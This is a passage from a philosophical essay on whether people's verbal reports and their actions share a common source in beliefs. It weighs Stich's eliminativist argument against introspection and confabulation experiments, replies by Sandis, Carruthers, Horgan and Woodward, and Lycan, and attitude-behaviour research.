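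These criticisms make the shoppers look less foolish, but they don't show that the shoppers were right about position. If moving a pair to the right made people more likely to choose it, then position affected their choices, and nearly all of them denied it. The study is therefore evidence against their explanations of why they preferred a pair, but nothing in it suggests that their words and their choices had separate causes. The shoppers made their choices by answering a question about quality. A woman who said that the pair on the right was the best presumably believed it, and would have taken that pair home if the interviewer had offered her one, so the study is a poor example of speech and action differing.

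### Could an outsider have guessed?

Smith and Miller also complained that Nisbett and Wilson's theory was hard to refute. If a person explains her behaviour correctly, Nisbett and Wilson can say that she applied a general theory that happened to be right. But Nisbett and Wilson did propose a test. If people have some special access to the causes of their judgments, they should explain those judgments more accurately than observers who have only read a short description of the situation. If observers do just as well, Nisbett and Wilson see no evidence of special access, even when the explanations are correct.

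Nisbett ran the test with Nancy Bellows. Women read a long file about an applicant for a job as a counsellor in a crisis centre. Different versions of the file included or left out five things:

- the applicant was physically attractive;
- she had superb academic credentials;
- she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk;
- she had been in a serious car accident;
- the reader was going to meet her.

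The readers judged how likeable, sympathetic, intelligent and flexible the applicant was and then said how much each of the five factors had influenced each judgment. Nisbett and Bellows compared readers of different versions to work out how much the factors had really influenced the judgments. Observers who had not read the file answered questions such as how much they would like someone if they knew she was attractive.

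The table gives correlations, where 1 means two sets of figures rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Judgment | Readers' reports and observers' guesses | Readers' reports and true influences |
|---|---|---|
| Liking | .89 | −.31 |
| Sympathy | .84 | .14 |
| Intelligence | .99 | .94 |
| Flexibility | .77 | .11 |

The readers were accurate about only one of the four judgments, intelligence. The observers were also accurate about intelligence, with a correlation of .98 between their guesses and the true influences, and did about as badly as the readers on the other three.

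Nisbett and Wilson conclude that readers and observers were relying on the same theories about what influences what. It is common knowledge in their culture that good grades make a person seem intelligent, but few people know that we tend to rate someone more favourably if we expect to meet her. Nisbett and Wilson think that people get such theories from explicit rules, cultural assumptions, or noticing which things occur together, or, failing those, from whether the cause seems to resemble the effect. On this view, a man who says that he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there has asked himself why people enjoy parties, and then needs only to check that the reason could apply to this one, for example that his worst enemies weren't there.

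The theory also predicts when people will explain themselves correctly. If a stranger walks up to a man and hits him, the man will know why he dislikes the stranger, because the cause is obvious and plausible. People will give the wrong explanation when the real cause seems too trivial, such as where something lay on a table, or when a more plausible cause is available. This accounts for much of what people said in the experiments. An outsider might also have mentioned the insomniacs' exams, made the shoppers' remarks about the stockings, or pointed to the detergent the students' mothers used.

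The evidence for a shared source is weaker than the correlations make it look. There were only five factors, so each correlation compares only five pairs of averages. Averaging would also hide what an individual might know about herself. If one reader cared a great deal about the spilled coffee, another did not care at all, and each said so correctly, their average might still be no more accurate than a stranger's guess. And when readers and observers were both nearly perfect, as they were about intelligence, the test could not have detected any special access the readers had. The test therefore shows that people's explanations were, on average, no better than guesses from outside, but not that each person was guessing.

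### Reports of pain and fear

The evidence so far is mostly about causal reports, but Stich also needs evidence about content reports. Two other experiments that Nisbett and Wilson describe come closer to providing it.

In 1969 Philip Zimbardo and colleagues gave people painful shocks during a learning task and then asked them to go through it again. They told some people that the research was very important, and let others think the experimenter was merely curious. People who accept pain for a poor reason might justify it to themselves by deciding that it isn't very painful. The people with the poor reason did learn faster the second time, and their skin showed weaker electrical reactions to the shocks. But they did not report significantly less pain than the others.

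In 1967 Stuart Valins and Alice Ray showed people who were afraid of snakes slides of snakes and slides of the word "shock", each of the latter followed by an electric shock. The participants heard what they took to be their own heartbeat, which sped up at the word but never at the snakes. Afterwards they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who had heard the same sounds but knew they were not heartbeats. But when asked how frightened they were of snakes, the participants showed no sign of having become less afraid.

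Nisbett and Wilson looked for every study of this general kind that had measured behaviour or bodily reactions and had also asked people about their feelings at about the same time. In 21 of the experiments they listed, people's reports did not differ significantly between the groups. In another six, the reports did differ, but less reliably than behaviour, and four were exceptions to this pattern. The 1966 shock experiment is one of the six, so people's reports of their feelings in that study did shift somewhat along with their behaviour. Two of the studies gave a correlation between report and behaviour, which was about zero in both. Nisbett and Wilson wrote to the other investigators, three of whom still had the data, and those correlations were also close to zero.

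This is the best support for Stich's premise in the older literature, but it consists largely of null results. A small experiment can easily miss a real difference in people's answers, especially if participants answer only one or two questions. Participants may also differ in how much fear they call "very frightened", which weakens any correlation between what people say and what they do.

In other experiments, a false explanation did change what people said. Zanna and Cooper (1974), in *Dissonance and the pill*, had people write essays and gave some of them a good deal of choice about whether to do so. People who feel they have a choice normally shift their opinions toward what they have written, apparently because this makes them less uncomfortable. The shift almost disappeared when participants could blame a pill for their discomfort, and it grew when they thought the pill should have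 relaxed them. Because participants reported these opinions, a pill's effect in such experiments can extend to speech as well as nonverbal behaviour.

### Students who heard that grades improve

Wilson and Linville (1982), in *Improving the Academic Performance of College Freshmen*, tried to change students' behaviour by giving them a less worrying explanation for poor results. A first-year student who does badly may conclude that he isn't clever enough for college. The worry makes it harder to study, and his work gets worse. If he learns that most people struggle at first, he can put his results down to something temporary, worry less and do better.

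Wilson and Linville chose 40 first-year students at Duke University who were worried about their work and thought they could have done better. They told half the students that grades usually improve, and showed them videos of four older students who described a steady rise in their own grades. Half of each group listed reasons grades might improve after the first year, while the other half wrote about the divorce rate.

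Students who had received the information answered 70% of a set of reading questions correctly, against 58% for the rest, although they solved no more anagrams. A year later, one of the 20 had left college, against five of the 20 others. Among those who stayed and let the researchers see their records, grades had risen by an average of 0.34 points in the informed group and fallen by 0.05 in the other. (An American grade average normally runs from 0 to 4.)

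The students' self-reports followed a different pattern. The information did not improve their mood, and in the first week it left them less pleased with how their year was going. Listing reasons improved their mood, but only in the first week, and it had no effect on their test results, their grades or whether they stayed in college. Informed students expected a larger rise in their grades by graduation than the others, 0.45 points against 0.24. But across individual students, those expectations did not correlate significantly with reading scores, staying in college or the actual change in grades.

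Wilson and Linville explain this by hypothesising that behaviour and self-reports have different causes. One set of processes changes people's attributions, expectations and feelings, and these change their behaviour. People have poor access to all of this. When asked how they feel, they use a separate explanatory system to try to work out the answer and put it into words. If that is right, an intervention could influence one system without influencing the other, as the information and the list of reasons seemed to do.

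Wilson and Linville describe a neater example, an earlier experiment by Wilson, Hull and Johnson. Some people received a reward for playing with an interesting puzzle. Later, when they were free to do as they liked, they played with it less than people who had received nothing, as if the reward had made them like it less. They did so whether or not the experimenters had asked them to think about why they had initially played with it, but they said they liked it less only if they had been asked.

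Together these two experiments are better evidence for Stich than the insomnia study, because the psychologists predicted that thinking about reasons would affect speech but not behaviour. But the student experiment has two weaknesses. Wilson and Linville treat the difference between one student leaving and five as significant, with a probability of about 6% that chance would produce a difference at least that large. An exact calculation, which suits such small numbers better, puts the probability at about 18%. The informed students also had slightly lower grades to begin with, 2.58 against 2.87, and low scores tend to rise toward the average without any help. Wilson and Linville think this is unlikely to explain the improvement but admit they cannot rule it out.

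The missing correlations are also weaker evidence than they seem. The correlation between expecting better grades and staying in college was .21, which, with about 40 students, is compatible with no relation or with one twice as strong. Mood is also an odd candidate for the state that guides reading comprehension. The belief that ought to have mattered was that one's grades would improve, and the informed students both expected more improvement and achieved more.

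### How much of Stich's premise survives

The experiments give good support to the claim that people often fail to recognise what has influenced them and offer plausible causes instead, which is a smaller claim than Stich's. The studies of shoppers and word pairs support it, even allowing for their critics' objections, but the insomnia study adds almost nothing.

Some evidence also suggests that reports of pain, fear, liking and mood can stay the same when behaviour changes, or change when behaviour does not. This finding is less well established, and it does not show that there are two independent systems. Wilson and Linville say only that the explanatory system is "at least partially independent" of the processes behind behaviour. On their account, attributions and expectations still guide what people do, and the explanatory system tries to describe them, sometimes correctly. This is much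 closer to one set of content-bearing states that people are bad at reporting than to two stores, neither of which contains beliefs.

None of the experiments tested whether ordinary assertions about the world have a separate source from action, and their designs depend on some of them not having one. Storms and Nisbett told an insomniac that a pill would make her heart race. If asked that evening what the pill did, she would presumably have repeated what she had heard. Their explanation of why she slept better depends on the same information having affected her in bed, which means that what she would have said about the pill and how she slept shared a source.

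## Do false explanations of behaviour make reports of belief unreliable?

An insomniac who says she slept well because her exam went well may be wrong about the cause. But she presumably did think the exam had gone well, and nothing in the experiment suggests otherwise. A defender of belief can say the same about most of the studies behind Stich's argument. They found mistakes in people's reports of causes, and people could make all of those mistakes while reporting their beliefs correctly. The two psychologists who did most to discredit causal reports accepted something close to this.

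### What Nisbett and Wilson concede

Near the end of their 1977 article, Nisbett and Wilson ask why people feel so sure that they can observe their own mental processes if they can't. Part of their answer is that people do have "a great storehouse of private knowledge". A person knows facts about her own past, what she is attending to and what she is sensing. Nisbett and Wilson are more cautious about emotions, evaluations and plans. They put "knowledge" of these in quotation marks and say only that almost all psychologists and philosophers would credit a person with more of it than an observer has.

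They call these things contents, as opposed to the processes that produce them. People easily confuse the two because some contents occur partway through a process. An acquaintance of theirs claimed to know exactly how he had just remembered his mother's maiden name. He said he had thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. He was probably right that he had thought of his uncle, but that doesn't explain how he remembered his uncle's name.

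Knowing the contents of their own minds can also help people explain their behaviour. A man who hates being slapped on the back by strangers may know better than any onlooker why he dislikes someone he has just met at a party. Nisbett and Wilson accept such cases but think they are rare, and they add that private knowledge can mislead. Something vivid to the man may have had no influence on him, and an onlooker who never knew about it would not mistakenly cite it as a cause.

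Nisbett and Wilson base the concession on general agreement and on a list from an earlier paper by Edward Jones and Nisbett, not on an experiment. The list doesn't mention beliefs about ordinary facts, although it would be odd to accept that people know what they plan to do but not whether they think it will rain. The concession is also hard to reconcile with the experiments on pain and fear earlier in the same article. If people know their own emotions, those who went closer to the snake because they had become less afraid should have been able to say that they were less afraid.

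### One shopper's statements

Suppose someone in the stocking study chooses the pair on the far right and makes each of the statements in the table.

| What she says | Kind of statement | What the study shows about it |
|---|---|---|
| "This pair is the best quality." | Assertion about the stockings | It is false, because the four pairs were identical |
| "I think this pair is the best." | Content report | Nothing |
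| "I chose it because the knit is finer." | Causal report | The knit was no finer, and position influenced the shoppers' choices |
| "Its place on the table made no difference." | Causal report | It is false of the shoppers as a group, though it may be true of her |

The first two statements are easy to confuse. Her being wrong about the stockings is no reason to think she is wrong about her opinion of them. If anything, the study depends on her having a mistaken opinion, since Nisbett and Wilson wanted to know what had produced it.

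Her remark about the knit is harder to assess because it combines three claims: that the knit is finer, that she thought so when she chose the pair, and that this thought led her to choose it. The first is false. If the idea came to her only when the interviewer asked for a reason, the other two are false as well. The study cannot show when the idea came to her, because the interviewers recorded only what the shoppers said.

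### A mechanism that copies beliefs

If she is good at reporting her opinions and bad at explaining them, she may be using different mechanisms for the two jobs. Nichols and Stich proposed this in *Mindreading*, their 2003 book. They separate detecting a mental state from reasoning about it. For detecting her own beliefs, they suggest that a person has a "monitoring mechanism", which they add to their diagram of the single belief box. It works like this:

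1. It copies a representation from the belief box, such as *it will rain*.
2. It puts the copy into the frame *I believe that …*
3. It places the result, *I believe that it will rain*, in the belief box with the others.

The woman with the umbrella now has a belief about her belief, which she can put into words like any other. The mechanism works without information about how she has been behaving or how minds work, so she could use it while lying still in the dark.

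Explaining behaviour takes much more than reporting a belief. It requires information about how beliefs, desires and circumstances lead people to act, and Nichols and Stich think that people apply the same information to themselves and to others. A shopper who doesn't know that people tend to favour whatever is on the right will explain her own choice wrongly, and would make the same mistake about a stranger's. This fits the job-applicant experiment, in which readers and observers made much the same mistakes about what influences people's judgments. The shopper's monitoring mechanism could still be copying her opinion of the stockings perfectly.

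The proposal is surprising coming from Stich, because the monitoring mechanism connects the two systems he separated in 1983. The mechanism copies the belief that leads the woman to fetch her umbrella, so when she says "I think it's going to rain", she is reporting a state that guides what she does.

The proposal shows that people could make every mistake Nisbett and Wilson found and still have accurate access to the beliefs they act on. Those mistakes therefore cannot show that speech and action draw on separate stores. But Stich's acceptance of a monitoring mechanism is not evidence that people have one. The diagram also starts from a single belief box, and a mind with two stores could have a monitoring mechanism that copied only from the verbal one.

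### The consideration and the cause

In *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, the philosopher Constantine Sandis (2015) goes further and defends many of the explanations too. He points out that someone who asks "Why did you choose that pair?" may want to know either what caused the shopper to choose as she did or which consideration she acted on. The consideration is something she takes to be a fact about the world, such as that the knit is finer, and she can act on it even if it is false.

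The position of a pair of stockings is almost never a consideration in favour of choosing them. But it might lead a shopper to think they are smoother, and she might then choose them for that. If she explains her choice by saying "because they're smoother", she correctly reports the consideration she acted on, even though she is wrong about the stockings. Sandis illustrates the difference between the reason something happens and someone's reason for doing it with a cow that dies of mad cow disease. The disease is the reason for the cow's death, but it would be absurd to call it the cow's reason for dying.

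He finds a clearer case in 1950s market research. The Color Research Institute gave housewives the same detergent in three different boxes and asked them to try it for a few weeks. They said the powder from the bright yellow box was too strong, and some said it had ruined their clothes. Many complained that the powder from the mainly blue box left clothes looking dirty. They were delighted with the powder from the third box. The colours presumably caused these opinions. But if one of the women then bought the third detergent because she thought it cleaned better, her opinion still explains why she bought it.

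Sandis suggests testing such cases by asking whether the packaging would have led her to buy the detergent whatever she thought of the powder. If so, the reason she gives has no effect on what she does. Otherwise, the packaging works by changing her opinion of the powder, and her explanation and the psychologist's can both be true.

The detergent probably passes the test, since the women had weeks to form an opinion. Sandis thinks that position on a table also works by changing people's beliefs, and says that the data confirm this, which is too strong a claim for the stocking study. The shoppers were judging quality, so they presumably formed some opinion of it, but nobody checked whether they had noticed anything about the knit before they were asked. His distinction also doesn't help with their denial that position had any effect. Sandis fairly asks what the interviewer meant by an effect,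 and on what, but it is hard to find a reading on which nearly all of them were right.

The distinction matters outside the laboratory. Sandis imagines an employer, Frank, who hires Arno rather than Maureen because he believes that Arno types faster. In fact Maureen types at least as fast, and Frank thinks otherwise because of a bias he is unaware of. Frank can correctly report the consideration he acted on without knowing that he is biased. Anyone investigating the appointment would need to know about both the consideration and the bias, but asking Frank would reveal only the consideration.

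Sandis accepts that people sometimes make up their reasons. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt described people who condemned harmless violations of a taboo, such as incest. They offered one reason after another, dropped each when the interviewer showed that it was irrelevant, and went on condemning the act. Their reasons plainly had no effect on their verdict. But nobody would doubt that they thought the act was wrong, so their reports of what they believed were accurate even though their explanations were false.

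### Interpreting oneself

Peter Carruthers (2009), in *How we know our own minds*, argues that people learn about their own beliefs and decisions by interpreting themselves, with the same faculty they use to interpret other people. Psychologists call this faculty mindreading, meaning the everyday ability to work out what someone thinks or wants. Carruthers therefore rejects the assumption that people observe their beliefs and only have to guess at the causes of their behaviour.

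Carruthers thinks that the mindreading faculty has direct access to what a person sees and hears, and to her mental images and silent speech. It can therefore detect without interpretation that the woman by the window is seeing dark clouds or picturing a wet street. It has no such access to her beliefs and decisions, so it has to infer them. If the words "better take the umbrella" run through her mind as she reaches for the stand, the faculty interprets the words and the movement much as it would if they were her neighbour's, and infers that she thinks it will rain. This happens quickly and unconsciously. She is aware only of the conclusion, so she supposes that she found the belief simply by looking into her mind. Carruthers holds that we should give this common-sense conviction no weight.

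His theory requires that people have beliefs, since a person can misinterpret her beliefs only if she has some. It therefore does not support eliminativism, but it does threaten the contrast between reports of belief and explanations of behaviour. If people infer what they believe as well as why they acted, evidence that they make one inference badly becomes relevant to the other.

According to Sandis, Carruthers complains that Nisbett and Wilson focused too much on mistakes about causes and too little on cases in which people invent the mental event they offer as the cause. For example, a man who picks up an umbrella because a hypnotist told him to might say, "I decided to take it because it looked like rain." If he made no such decision, he is wrong about what went on in his mind as well as about what caused his action. A causal report can therefore contain a false report of a thought.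 Carruthers also relies on split-brain patients, who explain actions that the speaking half of the brain did not start.

Other evidence comes from healthy people who had not been hypnotised. In a 2003 study, Pablo Briñol and Richard Petty asked students to nod or shake their heads while listening to a message, telling them that this was to test headphones. Students who nodded agreed with the message more than those who shook their heads when its arguments were strong, but less when its arguments were weak. Briñol and Petty concluded that nodding had made the students more confident in whatever they were already thinking about the arguments. Carruthers can say that the students treated their own nods as a sign of what they thought, as they might have treated someone else's.

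An older experiment by Bem and McConnell, which Nisbett and Wilson describe, produced plainly false content reports. People wrote an essay against their own view, and those who felt they had a choice shifted toward it, as usual. Bem and McConnell then asked them what they had thought a week earlier, when their opinions were first measured. People in the control group remembered accurately, but those whose opinions had shifted said they had thought the same all along. Bem explained results like these by proposing that people infer their attitudes from what they do, so someone who freely argues for a policy concludes that she must be in favour of it.

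These people were sincere but wrong about what they had believed a week before, which casts doubt on people's reports of how their opinions have changed. It is less clear that they were wrong about their current opinions. Writing the essay may have changed their minds, which is how Nisbett and Wilson interpret the result. The head-nodding experiment leaves the same question open, because nodding may have changed the students' opinions rather than only their reports of them. To show that a current report is false, an experimenter would have to find that the old opinion still guided what the person did, and neither result shows this.

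Sandis replies to Carruthers that the housewives with the detergent did make the judgment they reported, but that the judgment was false. This seems right about the housewives, but Sandis also says that a hypnotised person acts on no consideration. If such a person sincerely reports acting on one, he credits himself with a thought he did not have, which is the kind of mistake Carruthers's argument requires.

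### The objections published in 2009

In a published comment on Carruthers's article, *Confabulation, confidence, and introspection*, Fiala and Nichols (2009) dispute his claim that people who confabulate feel as though they are introspecting. Nobody had ever asked the participants whether they felt that way, and their answers often sound unsure. The typical answer that Nisbett and Wilson quote from the experiment with pills and shocks begins "Gee, I don't really know". Philip Zimbardo gave "I guess maybe you turned the shock down" as typical of participants in his study. Thalia Wheatley, who has people carry out hypnotic suggestions and then asks them why, told Fiala and Nichols that her participants usually begin by saying they don't know. By contrast, people are usually quick and confident when they say what they are thinking. Fiala and Nichols take this difference as a sign that a different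 mechanism is at work.

They admit that this evidence is anecdotal and that low confidence in confabulated reports would not prove that introspection exists. Their comparison is also flawed because their examples are mostly answers to the question "why?", so they contrast hesitant reports of causes with confident reports of content. That supports the distinction between the two but leaves open where the confident reports come from. People can also be quick and sure when they interpret others, as when they see a red-faced man shouting and think he is angry. Someone interpreting herself can also draw on her silent speech and mental images, so she would have even more reason for confidence. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to be confident about false explanations too, whenever the supposed cause was noticeable and plausible.

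Fiala and Nichols also object to how Carruthers defines "interpretation". He counts a process as interpretative if it uses information about a person's circumstances, her behaviour or anything else in her recent mental life. But introspection also uses information about a person's mental life. The two must therefore differ in whether the access is direct, which is difficult to test by listening to what people say.

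Clinical conditions might provide a better test. If people use one faculty to understand both themselves and others, damage to it should affect both abilities. If they use two mechanisms, they should be able to lose either ability and keep the other. Some researchers think that autism makes it hard for people to understand other minds but leaves them able to know their own, and that schizophrenia can do the reverse. Carruthers examined both claims and concluded that neither condition separates the two abilities. Robbins replied in *Guilt by dissociation* (2009) that this conclusion was premature. Carruthers reviewed the evidence again in his response to the commentators, *Mindreading underlies metacognition* (2009), and kept his view.

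A similar argument concerns animals. Couchman, Coutinho and colleagues (2009), in *Metacognition is prior*, agree with Carruthers that a species that could monitor its own mind but not read others' would be dramatic evidence against his view. In the experiments, monkeys or dolphins make judgements, such as which of two groups of dots is larger, and can decline a trial instead of answering. They tend to decline the hard ones. Carruthers has questioned whether an animal must know that it is unsure to do this, since being unsure might be enough to make it avoid the trial. Even if the animals do monitor their uncertainty, this would not show that they know what they believe, so the experiments would give only indirect support to the idea that people can detect their beliefs without interpretation.

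*Introspection, confabulation, and dual-process theory* (2009), a favourable comment on Carruthers's article, concludes that all explanations people give of themselves are confabulations. This claim is about causal reports, so someone could accept it and still think that people are usually right about what they believe.

### How far the distinction holds

Wilson later gave up the contrast between content and process. In a 2002 book that Sandis quotes, he wrote that it "is not very tenable", and he replaced it with a contrast between the conscious self and an unconscious that people cannot observe. The original contrast does fail if it is meant to sort mental events into two kinds. When the man recalled his mother's maiden name, the thought of his uncle was both a content he could report and a step in the process.

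The contrast between content reports and causal reports doesn't depend on sorting mental events in this way. The woman can be wrong about why she took the umbrella but right that she expects rain, whether she knows about her belief by copying it, by interpreting herself or in some other way.

But the distinction cannot show that content reports are accurate. It does not answer the experiments on pain and fear, because participants in those were reporting how they felt, not explaining anything. It also gives little reason to trust reports of passing thoughts, such as "I noticed that the knit was finer" or "I had just decided to stop". People often mention such thoughts only because someone has asked them for an explanation, and they may then invent both the thought and its effect.

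Reports of ordinary beliefs seem more reliable. When somebody asks the woman whether she thinks it will rain, she can look at the sky and make up her mind. Sandis, drawing on the philosopher Richard Moran, holds that people normally know what they think in this way, without looking inward or interpreting themselves. Carruthers could accept much of this. Even if the woman has to interpret herself to know that she believes it will rain, she can say "It's going to rain" without doing so.

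With this method, she learns only what she thinks now. If she picked up the umbrella before anyone asked, she might look at the sky, decide that it will rain and truthfully say so, even though something else caused her to pick it up. To find out whether the belief she reports also guides her, an observer has to look at how what she says fits with what she does.

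## Does integrated behaviour still show that there are beliefs?

People usually act in line with what they say. A woman who says it will rain also takes in the washing and tells her sister to bring a coat. Her behaviour is integrated, meaning that one set of beliefs and desires makes sense of both her speech and her actions. Defenders of belief take this as evidence that she has beliefs. Stich's two-store picture threatens that inference, as do the many occasions when people say one thing and do another.

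### Horgan and Woodward's reply

Two years after Stich's book, Horgan and Woodward answered both him and Paul Churchland, a philosopher who argued that neuroscience would replace folk psychology. They mainly argue that both men expect too close a fit between folk psychology and the sciences of the mind and brain. They agree that science could show folk psychology to be false, for instance if a radical form of behaviourism, which explains behaviour without any inner states, turned out to be right. They claim only that its principles are largely correct and that everyday descriptions of what people believe and want are often true, so their view allows for a principle or two to be false.

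Horgan and Woodward reject Daniel Dennett's suggestion that beliefs are useful fictions for predicting behaviour, a view that would make beliefs compatible with almost anything scientists might find in the brain. They object that a fiction can't cause anything, whereas "she took the umbrella because she thought it would rain" is supposed to give a cause. Their position is consistent, but it leaves them open to Stich's argument in a way that Dennett is not, because if beliefs are causes, it matters whether speech and action have the same ones.

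They first address Churchland's complaint that folk psychology does not explain sleep, mental illness or how people catch a ball. They reply that there was never any reason to expect a theory of ordinary action to explain such things. Churchland also complained that folk psychology had stagnated for twenty-five centuries. They think it has changed, since people now explain behaviour more by circumstances and less by fixed character than they did in the eighteenth century, and are readier to mention unconscious motives. In any case, most people who use folk psychology are like detectives, who apply general truths about causes and don't need to discover new ones. People have long explained a camel's death by lack of water, and nobody thinks such explanations are false because they are old.

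Churchland's main complaint was that nobody could reduce folk psychology to neuroscience by matching each kind of mental state with a kind of brain state. Horgan and Woodward answer with the philosopher Donald Davidson's view that every particular mental event is a particular brain event, although no laws link kinds of mental event to kinds of brain event. The woman's belief about rain could be one sort of brain state and her neighbour's another, and each could still have the effects described in folk psychology.

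This is a good reply to anyone who rejects beliefs because neuroscience has no category for them, but a weaker reply to the claim that speech and action have separate causes. On Davidson's view, the woman's belief about rain is one event in her brain, and that event has to cause both her remark and her reaching for the umbrella. If two brain events caused them separately, a defender could say that the belief consists of both brain events together, as a handshake consists of what two people do. That would be reasonable as long as the two were consistent. If one represented rain and the other a dry day, it would be hard to say what the combination represented.

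### What the pill experiments take for granted

Horgan and Woodward also point out that many theories in psychology use concepts recognisably like belief, desire and judgment. Their examples include attribution theory, which the pill experiments were meant to test, and cognitive dissonance theory, which holds that people change their opinions to relieve the discomfort of having acted against them. Stich's evidence came from this research, so his argument seems to rely on the sort of state it is supposed to show does not exist.

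The insomnia study shows why it is hard to explain behaviour without those states. The pill was inert, so any difference in how the groups slept was due to what the experimenters had said about it. An insomniac who attributes her racing heart to the pill is in a state that represents the pill as the cause. Without the content of that state, nothing would connect what the experimenters said with how people slept.

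The philosopher Frances Egan has used attribution theory in the same way, as a branch of psychology that invokes beliefs and desires. Stich replies that attribution theory has hardly been flourishing, but his argument doesn't depend on this, since he thinks there are better examples. He questions whether such theories use the everyday notion of content. Robert Cummins, another philosopher of psychology, argued that theories which treat the mind as a computer do not. In a theory of vision, a state might count as representing an edge because it keeps track of edges. That description would still have been true of Mrs. T's visual system after she lost her memory, whatever had happened to her belief about McKinley. Stich thinks it unlikely that social psychologists have also switched to a different notion of content without noticing, but he wants someone to check.

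A defender of belief can allow psychologists to revise the everyday notion. Moore (2021), in *Belief and Cognitive Science*, argues that belief has a place in cognitive science, but accepts that researchers should keep refining the concept and that it may eventually split into several.

The appeal to the psychologists' own theories works well against anyone who thinks the experiments show that no states with content guide behaviour. It doesn't refute Stich, who could accept that a state in the nonverbal store represents the pill as the cause of the insomniac's racing heart, but would deny that this state is a belief, because the insomniac can't report it.

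### Beliefs that people cannot report

Everyday explanations allow for beliefs that people can't or won't report. A father says he trusts his daughter's driving, but he waits at the window whenever she is due home. His wife might say that he thinks his daughter will crash and can't admit it to himself. People also correct one another's explanations, for example by telling an irritable friend that he is just tired, not angry about the dishes. Horgan and Woodward count the growing use of unconscious beliefs as a sign that folk psychology can improve. If they are right, folk psychology can describe, in its own terms, a result in which behaviour changes and speech does not.

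But if the father's wife can invent a hidden belief whenever his words and actions differ, no mismatch could count against folk psychology. Her explanation needs support from more than the one habit it was meant to explain. A father who really thought his daughter would crash might also refuse to lend her the better car, and jump whenever the phone rang. If all he ever did was stand at the window, that might just be a habit. The pill experiments usually measured one response, such as the strength of shock a person would accept, so they can't show whether the state behind it would have affected anything else.

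Whether a belief must show in both speech and action is partly a question about the everyday concept of belief. *Behavioral circumscription*, a survey on which Stich was one of many collaborators, tested whether more than 5,000 people in 22 countries would count someone as believing that *p* only if her nonverbal behaviour matched her assertion that *p*. When a person in a story sincerely asserted something, participants tended to say that she believed it, even though her behaviour suggested otherwise.

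The survey is awkward for Stich's 1983 view that a belief must guide action, since people in many cultures seem not to require that. It also gives little support to the father's wife, since people went by what the person said and didn't credit her with the belief that her behaviour suggested. But the story described only one mismatch, and people may have assumed that the person was otherwise normal. They might answer differently about someone whose words never had anything to do with her actions.

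### Granny and the beer

Lycan defends the existence of beliefs without relying on any theory in psychology. His argument follows G. E. Moore's reply to the claim that there are no material objects. Moore pointed out that he had hands, and he was more certain of this than of any philosophical premise an opponent could use to deny it. Likewise, Lycan is more certain that Granny wants a beer and believes there is one under the sofa than of the philosophical premises behind eliminativism.

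Eliminativists reply that their premises are scientific. Lycan accepts that some are, and that science can overturn common sense, as it did when people thought the earth was flat. But he argues that an eliminativist also needs a philosophical principle to get from the science to the conclusion that there are no beliefs. Stich's argument relies on the principle that a state must influence both speech and action to be a belief. Experiments might show that speech and action have separate causes, but no experiment shows that this principle is true.

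Lycan thinks it would not help to say that the principle is true simply because of what "belief" means. The more an experiment could threaten such a principle, the less plausible it is that the principle is true by definition. The meaning of "belief" may well include the claim that, other things being equal, someone who believes that *p* is disposed to assert that *p*, but this claim would remain true if there were two stores. The discovery of two stores would refute the claim that a single inner state produces both a believer's assertions and her actions. But that claim is unlikely to be part of the meaning, since behaviourists denied that beliefs were inner states of any kind without contradicting themselves.

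This seems to matter a good deal for the strong conclusion and rather little for the weak one. Lycan himself suggests a compromise. Physicists found that a granite boulder is mostly empty space, yet it is still solid in the sense that nobody can put a hand through it. Science might similarly make us separate a superficial sense of "believe" from a more demanding one. Granny could then believe, in the superficial sense, that there is beer under the sofa, whatever the arrangement inside her head. We would still not know whether one state leads her both to mention the beer and to look for it, and a person who relies on her reports needs to know that.

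### From words to actions

In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Jerry Fodor gave a well-known example of how much people can predict from words. A stranger telephones from another state and asks whether he would like to lecture there next Tuesday. Fodor says yes, and that he will be on the three o'clock flight. The stranger goes to the airport on Tuesday and finds him there. No physicist could have predicted from the sound of Fodor's voice where his body would be a week later. The stranger predicted it by supposing that Fodor meant what he said and would act on it.

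The natural explanation is that one intention, together with a belief about when the plane left, produced the promise and then the journey. Lycan lists among the common defences of folk psychology the claim that we can't predict what people do without appealing to beliefs. He thinks this defence could be made powerful, although his own argument doesn't use it. Someone who agrees with Dennett could accept all the predictions and still call beliefs fictions. Horgan and Woodward's demand for real causes is therefore important to the case, because it means that the agreement between words and actions needs a causal explanation.

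Jenson applies much the same standard and reaches the opposite conclusion. He calls a theoretical entity robust if independent ways of measuring it give the same result, and fragile if they give very different ones. He argues that a sufficiently fragile entity doesn't exist, and that recent experiments show radical differences between what people's reports and their nonverbal behaviour indicate about their beliefs. The philosopher J. Robert Thompson calls such patterns a pervasive part of human activity, and mentions a hiker trembling on a transparent ledge over the Grand Canyon who sincerely denies that he is afraid.

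Fodor's flight and the trembling hiker can't show how often words and actions agree. Experiments designed to make words and actions disagree can't show this either, because they don't sample typical cases. Psychologists who study attitudes have spent decades measuring the agreement more directly.

### How well do statements predict actions?

Early research suggested that what people say can be a poor guide to what they do. In a study published in 1934, the sociologist Richard LaPiere described travelling around the United States with a young Chinese couple in the early 1930s, when prejudice against Chinese people was widespread. They went to 251 hotels, restaurants and similar places, and only one turned them away. About six months later, LaPiere wrote to the same places to ask whether they would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, more than 90% said no.

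The case seems to show that speech and action have separate causes, but there are simpler explanations. The person who answered the letter may not have been the person at the desk. The letter asked about an unknown member of a group, while the receptionist saw two pleasant, well-dressed people with a white companion and would have had to refuse them to their faces. A proprietor could have believed throughout that Chinese guests were bad for business and still accepted these two to avoid a scene.

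In 1969 the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed several dozen studies that had measured both people's attitudes and their behaviour. The correlations were rarely above .30 and often close to zero. He concluded that attitudes were more likely to be unrelated or only slightly related to behaviour than closely related to it. If later research had not challenged this conclusion, Jenson could have called belief fragile on Wicker's evidence alone.

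Later reviews found more agreement. Stephen Kraus combined 88 studies in 1995 and found an average correlation of .38 between attitudes and later behaviour. Stated intentions predict behaviour better. Paschal Sheeran pooled 422 studies in 2002 and found an average correlation of .53 between intentions and behaviour, which means that differences in stated intentions accounted for about 28% of the variation in what people did.

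Sheeran also looked at studies of exercise, condom use and cancer screening that counted how many people had kept to their intentions. Typically, 53% of those who intended to act did so, compared with 7% of those who didn't intend to. So people who say they won't do something are usually right, but those who say they will are right only slightly more than half the time. They are still more than seven times as likely to act as people who say they won't.

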